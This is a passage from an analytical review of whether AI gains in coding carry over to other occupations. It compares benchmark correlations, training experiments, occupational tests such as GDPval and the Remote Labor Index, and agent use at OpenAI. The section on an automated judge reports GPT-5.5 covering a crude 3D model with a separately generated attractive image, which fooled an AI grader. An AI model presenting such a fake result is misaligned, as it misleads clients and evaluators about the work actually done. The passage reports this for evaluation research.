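Release dates inflate the correlations as well. As Epoch AI points out, models released several years apart differ on almost any task. A table of scores that covers a long period will therefore show a strong general factor whatever the cause. Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 points, so the adjustment might make little difference or a large one. *Quantifying construct validity* adjusted for model size, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

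Zhu also tested how well a model's scores on other benchmarks predict its score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, the average score on the other eleven explained 77% of the variation between models, while release date and scale alone explained 46%. The eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well academic and coding scores would predict the results by themselves.

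The tests in these tables are also rather alike, since most pose a written problem that software can mark. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on another about 80% of the time within a category and 75% of the time across categories. These correlations are a respectable guide for choosing between models, but they are of little use for forecasting performance on work that resembles none of the 17 benchmarks.

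### Acceleration without equal units

Benchmarks that rise together may not rise at the same speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, which requires working machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the following six months.

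For the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. But all three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and which are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

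Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, although it is also a programming benchmark. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the speed-up most likely did not extend to every kind of coding.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that such comparisons of speed mean anything. To say that progress has accelerated, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

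The Capabilities Index does not solve this problem, because its units depend on the S-shaped curve it assumes. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Time horizons have natural units, but Lewis shows that they give odd results as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

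Lewis also suggests that changes in the tests could have produced the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. Adding them to an index favours those models. METR's measure changes in a similar way, moving from very short software tasks to longer ones that may separate good models from bad ones more sharply. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once models got past the short tasks. The two measures would agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the acceleration was real. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

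The objection doesn't apply to rankings or dates. If models reached a given standard in programming in 2025 and reach the corresponding standard in accountancy in 2027, the delay is two years on any scale. Someone still has to decide which standards correspond. By contrast, claims that AI is improving twice as fast in one field as in the other depend on units that nobody has justified.

### Adding code to pretraining

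Training experiments avoid the common-cause problem by changing one thing at a time. Some change pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Code usually makes up 10% to 30% of that collection.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that training on code helps models with tasks other than programming. The models did best overall when about a quarter of the training text was code, but a share above three-quarters badly damaged their performance on tasks that need factual knowledge. People have often used this result to argue that code teaches models to reason.

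Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a collection of ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and trained models from scratch with and without the code in it. The models trained with code were much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics. They matched the other models on easy school problems but scored 47% lower on olympiad problems. They also scored about 2% lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense.

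Zhao and colleagues trace the disagreement to what counts as code. The 2024 study included web formats such as HTML and Markdown, which contain a lot of ordinary explanation. Zhao's team removed only standalone programs. Both versions kept pages that mix code with explanations, such as a worked financial calculation with its script. On their account, a model learns to reason from the worked explanation and learns little reasoning from the program alone.

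Their experiment also measures the effect of replacing other text with code, because the total amount of text stayed fixed. Removing code made room for more of everything else, including mathematics. If code had made up 20% of the collection, the model trained without it would have read 25% more mathematical text. The 14% therefore includes the benefit of the text that replaced the code. Companies face the same trade-off when they choose training data, but the result doesn't show that adding code to the same amount of mathematics would make a model worse at mathematics.

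*The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code from 25% to 45% across nine mixtures. In models with about a billion parameters, more code correlated with lower scores on HellaSwag (−0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), the same two tests on which Zhao's models did worse. PIQA is about the physical world, which programs seldom describe. More code also correlated with higher scores on questions about social situations, but that correlation was 0.51, and with only nine mixtures, anything below about 0.67 could easily be chance.

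*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also tested adding code, but at a later stage of training. It compared four versions of each of 14 models: the original, and versions trained further on code, on ordinary language, or on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions trained further on code came first on 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks and on 64% of language tasks. Chance alone would put one of them first half the time, so the benefit is clear for mathematics and modest for ordinary language.

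### Imitation and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, companies can train a model further by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce solutions from another source, often a stronger model, instead of learning from its own attempts.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two on the same mathematics problems. They began with Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized open model. One copy imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The other received only a reward for each correct final answer. Neither copy trained on anything except mathematics, and the researchers then tested both on other subjects:

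| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health-care questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

The copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics. Outside mathematics, training by imitation made the model worse at most things, including programming, while reinforcement learning made it at least slightly better at everything.

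Converting the last column into log-odds allows a rough comparison of the gains across subjects. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics by 1.11 units, science by 0.61, programming by 0.48, health-care questions by 0.11 and instruction-following by 0.04. Programming therefore gained a bit over 40% as much as mathematics, and health care about 10%. These results come from one model and one training run. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to answer questions at all, which models fresh from pretraining do badly. On a planning test, both copies jumped from 10.7 to above 65, a gain that is hard to attribute to better mathematics.

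Huan and colleagues found the same contrast across more than 20 existing models. They suggest that a model trained to imitate another has to copy its wording as well as its reasoning, which changes how it writes about everything, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviour more common. They compared each trained copy's word choices with the original model's and found that the copy trained by reinforcement learning had changed much less.

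A later experiment suggests that the problem comes more from imitating outputs the model did not produce than from imitation itself. *ROSS* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on selected parts of its own attempts at mathematics, and the model improved on every test of code and instruction-following. A version trained simply to imitate its own successful attempts improved even more on all three non-mathematics tests for which the paper compares the two.

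The same method did not work in reverse. Training on code left the model's results on three sets of competition mathematics practically unchanged, with differences of −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points. In Zhao's pretraining experiments, too, adding mathematical text raised competitive programming scores by up to 37%, while adding code had no effect on difficult mathematics. Extrapolating from code to other work relies on transfer from code, which has been weaker than transfer to code.

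Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer even between closely related tasks. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) reports that models trained this way on competition problems in one programming language improved little on the same kind of problem in another, and sometimes got worse.

### SWE-bench specialists on other Django tasks

Django is a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, and 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from its code. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model trained to fix issues like these should also have improved at other Django work. They wrote three sets of tasks. In generation, the model writes a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its description. In completion, it finishes a method from its first half. In repair, it finds and fixes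 a damaged method using an error report.

They then tested seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench, as well as the models those groups had started from. They added LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table gives the change in percentage points from each starting model:

| Model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
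| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other results fell. If each result were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five, so Shibaev and colleagues conclude only that the training produced no general improvement. The largest drops occurred partly because models no longer followed the requested answer format.

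Six of the seven models got slightly better at generation, but six got worse at completion and at repair. Repair seems the closest of the three to fixing issues, so apparent similarity between tasks was a poor guide to transfer.

The researchers also trained models on each of their own tasks and found the same pattern. The models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on. On the other tasks, they improved in five cases and got worse in 13.

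Only DeepSWE-Preview gained more often than it lost. Its developers used reinforcement learning alone, according to the review of earlier work in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), so the result fits what Huan and colleagues found. But DeepSWE-Preview started from a different base model, and except on repair, its scores changed by less than one point, which is about three tasks.

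### Habits that carry over

Mehta and his co-authors report much better transfer from their experiment. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in such a result. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried. It rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where the task is to add features to existing projects. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks can take experts hundreds of hours, it rose from one success in 20 to five in 20.

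The reward was the share of requested checks that an attempt passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks, for example, scored 0.25. The model made eight attempts at each task and learned from the differences in reward between them. Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. With pass-or-fail marking, all eight attempts at a task the model solves one time in ten would fail 43% of the time, leaving it nothing to learn from.

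Before training, Kimi's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model would lose track of a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break an existing function or rely on an assumption it had not checked. It avoided these mistakes on the tasks it solved only after training. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned how to finish work rather than new facts about programming. Their evidence is their own reading of selected pairs of attempts, but the explanation is plausible and would account for much of the disagreement with the Django study. Shibaev's team tested models in a single step, without tools, so a habit of running code and checking it against the request could not have helped.

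The two studies also differ in model size and training method, so habits may be only part of the explanation, but other work also suggests that they matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with the help of code. The model then also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy, and in all of them it used its tools over more steps and wrote shorter answers. The training taught it nothing about biology, so its improvement there seems to come from having learned when to stop and calculate.

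Checking and tool use are probably the skills most likely to carry over from code to accountancy or law, since an accountant, like a programmer, has to meet every requirement without disturbing what was already right. Knowledge and answer formats carry over much less. However, all six of Mehta's benchmarks involve programming or command-line work. The group's only result on transfer between code and office work is from office work to code. An earlier model trained on office tasks, none of them software engineering, rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. None of these experiments trained a model on code alone and then measured whether it drafted better leases or reconciled more accounts.

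Theory does not close that gap. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved a lower bound on a model's accuracy on new problems of the kind it trained on. For models they trained on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning or text-to-SQL, the bound was 6% to 11% below the measured accuracy. It applies only to the subject the model trained on. A bound for a different subject requires marked examples from that subject, and it then holds regardless of how the model was trained. With 1,000 marked tasks, a standard bound of the kind they use has a margin of about four percentage points. Testing a model on 1,000 leases would therefore reveal more about its lease drafting than any number of database exercises, provided that somebody can mark the leases.

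## Tests on work from many occupations

Since 2025, several groups have recruited people from many occupations to do this kind of marking. Their tests sample other work directly, so nobody has to infer performance on it from coding results. Most benchmarks still concern software, though, and some kinds of work have hardly any tests.

### What the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do in 1,016 American occupations. They used O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, to list 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

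They then showed GPT-5 a large sample of the tasks and asked which job families and skills each one involved, allowing several labels per task. A request for database-access code, for example, would presumably count as both computing and working with computers. When two people checked 90 of the tasks, their labels agreed with the model's about 90% of the time.

The tasks were overwhelmingly "computer and mathematical" work, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it supplied only 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and supplied 0.3%, or roughly 60 of the 19,179 examples. Coverage of skills was just as uneven. The two skills that benchmarks test most, getting information and working with computers, represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks hardly test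 dealing with other people, which matters in most jobs.

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills, but a family or skill counts as covered if even one task involves it. SWE-bench, the older benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, covers three job families.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. That fits the argument about verifiability, and it means that most of the published evidence comes from the kind of work that companies can most easily train AI on. Few people have measured how well AI does management or law, so the imbalance doesn't show that AI is bad at them.

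Some analysts think tests shouldn't mirror employment. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, including law, finance and chip design, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for forecasting AI companies' revenue, but it leaves out much of the work needed to test whether success in code extends to all work.

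Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on this benchmark despite being weak at the software tasks in it, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Ranking the models by their code would have placed it too low.

### Workers' ratings of AI answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into realistic scenarios of up to about 150 words, each containing all the information needed for a written answer. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

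Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each scenario in at most 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative, then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. The worker was not told that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

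Of the more than 60,000 ratings, 60% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8, and 27% were 9. Success varied between job families, but not by much:

| Job family | Rated 7 or higher | Change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 (not significant) |
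| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 |
| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 (not significant) |

The figure for repair work covers only its written parts, since the study excluded purely physical tasks. Computing came near the bottom of the 22 families, although AI is supposed to be strongest there. It may have ranked low because computing tasks are harder for people too, and the study did not adjust for difficulty.

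These success rates give a rough estimate of the family effects in the earlier statistical model. Across all 22 families, the difference between two families has a standard deviation of about 0.34 log-odds units. That is far below the illustrative value of 2, and also below 0.5, where extrapolation looked quite safe. So a model that does well at written, self-contained tasks in one occupation will probably do about as well at such tasks in another. The estimate does not cover tasks that need a screen, a spreadsheet or a conversation.

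The leading models of 2025 beat those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones, and with few exceptions the improvement was similar across job families. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Making a model larger, by contrast, helped mostly with short tasks.

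### Crashing waves and rising tides

The study's title refers to two ways AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement in the models moves a narrow band of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Workers who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, the success rate depends only weakly on task length, and it rises a little each year for every task.

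METR's software results look like a wave, and the workers' ratings look like a tide. The table compares METR's formula, for a model with a 100-minute horizon and a *β* of 0.6, with the curve Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their ratings:

| Time the task takes a person | METR's software curve | Written work in many occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 92% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 17% | 57% |
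| 100 hours | 3% | 50% |

The 50% time horizon isn't a useful measure on a curve this flat, because a tiny change in quality changes the horizon enormously. The last column implies a horizon of about 100 hours for an average of models that includes some from 2023. The best software horizon in August 2025, GPT-5's, was a little over two hours, and those older models were not fifty times better at office work than GPT-5 was at software.

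The same problem affects comparisons of speed. The odds of success grew more slowly in the workers' ratings than in METR's software tests, even though the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled faster, every 2.7 months rather than every four. METR's curve is steep, so three doublings a year multiply the odds of success on any given task by about six. In the workers' ratings, the odds grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. From the starting points in the table, the success rate on a ten-hour software task would go from 17% to 89% in two years, and on a ten-hour written task from 57% to 73%. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

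The workers' ratings suggest that AI can already do many long tasks acceptably but will take years to become reliable at them. Extrapolating from software would instead predict that AI will suddenly take over long office tasks, a fixed time after it does the same with code. The study projects that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 at the lowest acceptable standard. The researchers call this an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as it has. However, the newest model they studied dates from August 2025, so they have not tested whether the trend has sped up since.

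The type of work may not cause the difference in slope. If it did, the computing family should have had a steep curve like METR's, but its slope was −0.29, almost the same as the overall −0.27. Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 when they fitted their formula to METR's data. (METR's own *β* of 0.6 is equivalent to a steeper slope of about −2, probably because METR fits each model separately.) The format of the test may therefore matter more than the occupation. A week-long project normally involves gathering files, talking to people and building on earlier steps. In the test, the 150-word scenario already contains the information needed, and a 700-word answer leaves little room for one mistake to spoil later work.

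The researchers considered whether workers had misjudged how long the tasks take. To hide a slope as steep as the one in METR's data, a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they think implausible. Careless ratings would also flatten the curve, but about four in five ratings would have to be random to shrink the software column's 89-point range to the other column's 19 points. The researchers had already excluded workers who failed attention checks or gave contradictory answers.

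### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests require finished products such as spreadsheets, brochures and videos. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). One task is to design a sales brochure for an estate agent. The model receives the instructions and any files it needs, and experts in the occupation compare its work with a professional's.

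When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, experts rated GPT-5-high's work as at least as good as a professional's just over 40% of the time, according to Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. GPT-4o, released over a year earlier, scored 13.7%. By December scores had reached 70.9%, and OpenAI's updated results put the top model at about 74%. Two equally good professionals would each score 50%, or somewhat more with ties, so the best models are past parity on these tasks.

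Agents do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, with a few from elsewhere. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on the result. The project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

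The best agent automated 2.5% of projects, or about six, at launch in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score by July 2026 was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, or about 38 projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, up from $30. Agents could also now spend up to 24 hours on a project, use over 30 professional programs, and have a second agent criticise their work before they submitted it. Companies can do all this too, so the higher score is a better guide to what they could get from the models, but the rise is a poor measure of how fast the models themselves improved.

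### Why the scores are so far apart

Both tests mark the AI's work by comparing it with a professional's, but the projects in the Remote Labor Index are bigger, which seems to explain the lower scores on it. Suppose a project has five parts, and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole project right about 17% of the time (0.7^5), which is close to Fable 5's score.

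The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as human completion time increased, which suggests that project size wasn't the main reason they failed. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Because these were whole projects with real files, short scenarios and short answers can't fully explain the flat curve in the workers' ratings. However, the index mixes very different kinds of work, and length might still matter within each kind.

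The type of work is a better explanation for the low scores. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio work, which requires an agent to see what it has made and operate professional software. Such scores are expected, given METR's short time horizons for visual computer use. Among the failures that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes, 45.6% involved amateurish quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stops early. In others, a house's design changed between views.

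The researchers also excluded back-end development, which includes database-access code, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web-based platform. The index therefore leaves out some of the freelance work that AI does best, so the 15.8% figure probably understates how much of all remote freelance work agents could do.

The tests also differ in their instructions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's detailed task descriptions suit AI better than the vaguer ones real clients write. Still, Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, so agents weren't failing for lack of facts only the client knew.

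*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on messy material. In GDPval, for example, a reporter's task is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources. The corresponding task in JobBench is to compare water-quality data, official guidance and surveys from several years, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and then assemble the story. The files may contradict one another. The best agent scored 45.9% on JobBench's main set, when GDPval scores were above 70%. Scores on an easier set, with fewer reasoning problems and no need to search the web, fell between the two.

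The harder marking accounts for some of this gap. JobBench gives credit for a line of reasoning only if every step passes, and a language model does the marking. But JobBench also reports scores by occupational group, which allows a comparison between progress in computing and progress elsewhere. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both working through the coding tool Claude Code, scores changed as follows:

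| Occupational group | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 14.7 | 46.6 | 31.9 |
| Administration | 16.0 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Arts | 35.6 | 64.2 | 28.6 |
| Management | 15.2 | 38.8 | 23.6 |
| Business and finance | 27.8 | 46.1 | 18.3 |
| Computing and mathematics | 21.4 | 39.2 | 17.8 |

The models improved least on computing tasks. The main set has only 65 tasks, so the order of the groups is unreliable, but the general pattern is fairly good evidence that AI improved at other desk work as well as software over this period. The results can't show whether skills transferred from code or Anthropic also trained the models on office work.

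In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do whole jobs. Epoch AI's November test on its own work, in which no model met the standard of an employee, also suggests that high scores on such benchmarks would not mean AI could automate a profession.

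### An automated judge of freelance work

Human marking is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched the human evaluators' on four earlier models, which had an average success rate of 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

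In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, but GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, which requires the computer skills that agents lack.

This weakens the reply that companies can extend reinforcement learning to any field by having models grade the work. Training against such a judge would have rewarded the fake picture. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help researchers compare models. But a forecaster who relied on its scores would have overestimated how much freelance work AI could do by a factor of two to three.

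### Diagnosing simulated patients

Some of the most impressive results outside coding come from medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, so they had to choose what information to gather as well as make a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, while physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

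The cases that physicians found harder were, if anything, slightly easier for the system, which is another reason not to judge what AI can do by what people find difficult. The results are also clear evidence that AI can outperform professionals at demanding work unrelated to code. However, each simulated case has a known diagnosis, so a computer can check the answer much as it checks a program against tests. The results therefore fit the view that AI does best where answers are easy to verify, and they are weaker evidence about work where answers are harder to verify.

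Simulated cases omit a lot of what happens in a clinic. A real patient may describe a pain badly, forget to mention a medicine or be too embarrassed to answer. Somebody has to examine the patient by hand and notice things nobody thought to ask about. The doctor must then explain the diagnosis, agree on a treatment and change it if it doesn't work. A generalist would also normally consult a specialist about a baffling case, so the physicians' 36% is not the success rate of the health system.

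Medical journals also choose cases because they are unusual, while most patients in practice don't have a rare disease. Suppose a system recognises a certain disease in 83% of the patients who have it and wrongly suspects it in 1% of those who don't. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, fewer than 8% of the patients the system flags will have it. The rest may have further tests they don't need. A test made up only of cases with a difficult diagnosis can't measure how often a system would raise such false alarms.

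### Physical, managerial and caring work

For the study of workers' ratings, GPT-4 screened out 37% of the tasks in O\*NET before the test began, and many of those it kept were only partly text. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks by O\*NET's 41 work activities and found none for the physical or managerial ones. Wang and colleagues had found tasks for most of the 41, but they labelled individual tasks, and many O\*NET activities have both a physical and a digital form. For example, a model can do "coordination" tasks by scheduling meetings, without coordinating people on a building site.

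Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes results from a preview of AA-Robotics, an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. These scores are encouraging for planning physical tasks, but they don't show that a robot could fix a sink in an unfamiliar house. In METR's comparison, AI improved much more slowly at self-driving, the only physical task, than at software.

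Management has few tests because the work is hard to judge. A lack of robots doesn't explain the shortage, since managers do most of their work on computers. Workers accepted 56% of AI's answers to written management tasks, but those scenarios supplied all the facts. A real manager has to find out why a project is late from people who may not want to say, and it can take a year to learn whether a decision was right. A realistic trial would also need many teams, because each would produce only one result. If AI-run teams met their goals 60% of the time and human-run teams 50%, the trial would need nearly 400 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

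High scores in care work are easy to misread. Workers accepted 68% of AI's answers to written tasks in healthcare support, but nobody tested whether AI could wash a patient or calm someone who was frightened. The Remote Labor Index excludes even tutoring and customer service, which people often do online, because they require live contact with the client. Two of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined do test social interaction. A fair test of care would also have to include the views of the people receiving it, some of whom may object to being looked after by a machine however well it performs.

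## Evidence from AI systems in use

Records of AI in use cover work that people needed done anyway, even when files were missing or instructions were vague, whereas benchmarks use tasks prepared for a test. The most detailed records come from AI companies, whose researchers now give a large part of their work to agents.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often coding agents finished researchers' tasks without a person stepping in. The rates rose steeply between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

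| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are requests that researchers made in the course of their work. Nobody designed them as a test or timed a person doing them. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI first scored them by using an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. OpenAI has since updated the method, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

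The September figures left out every task with an uncertain outcome. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a script gives different scores on two machines, then closes the session without replying. The agent may have found the answer, or the researcher may have given up. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 have uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

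The time estimates are also uncertain. In a separate study, Epoch AI gave three models the description and a sample of the changed lines from each of about 7,500 finished code changes. The models estimated how long each change would take a person, and Epoch AI used the median. But finished code doesn't show whether someone spent a day finding the one line to change. Records of a whole session may reveal more, but any estimate is still a guess at how long a person would have taken, since no person did the work.

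Counting only unassisted successes understates how useful the agents were. OpenAI found in September that over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that proportion still held in October, researchers and agents would together have completed at least 70% of such tasks, twice the unassisted rate. The true figure may be lower, since better agents need less help.

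The same September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two statements are compatible, because "can carry out" doesn't specify how often and "under human direction" allows for help. But the announcement described tasks, and it gave no evidence that AI could now do an intern's whole job.

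### Training runs and serving code

Success varied widely by type of work. OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

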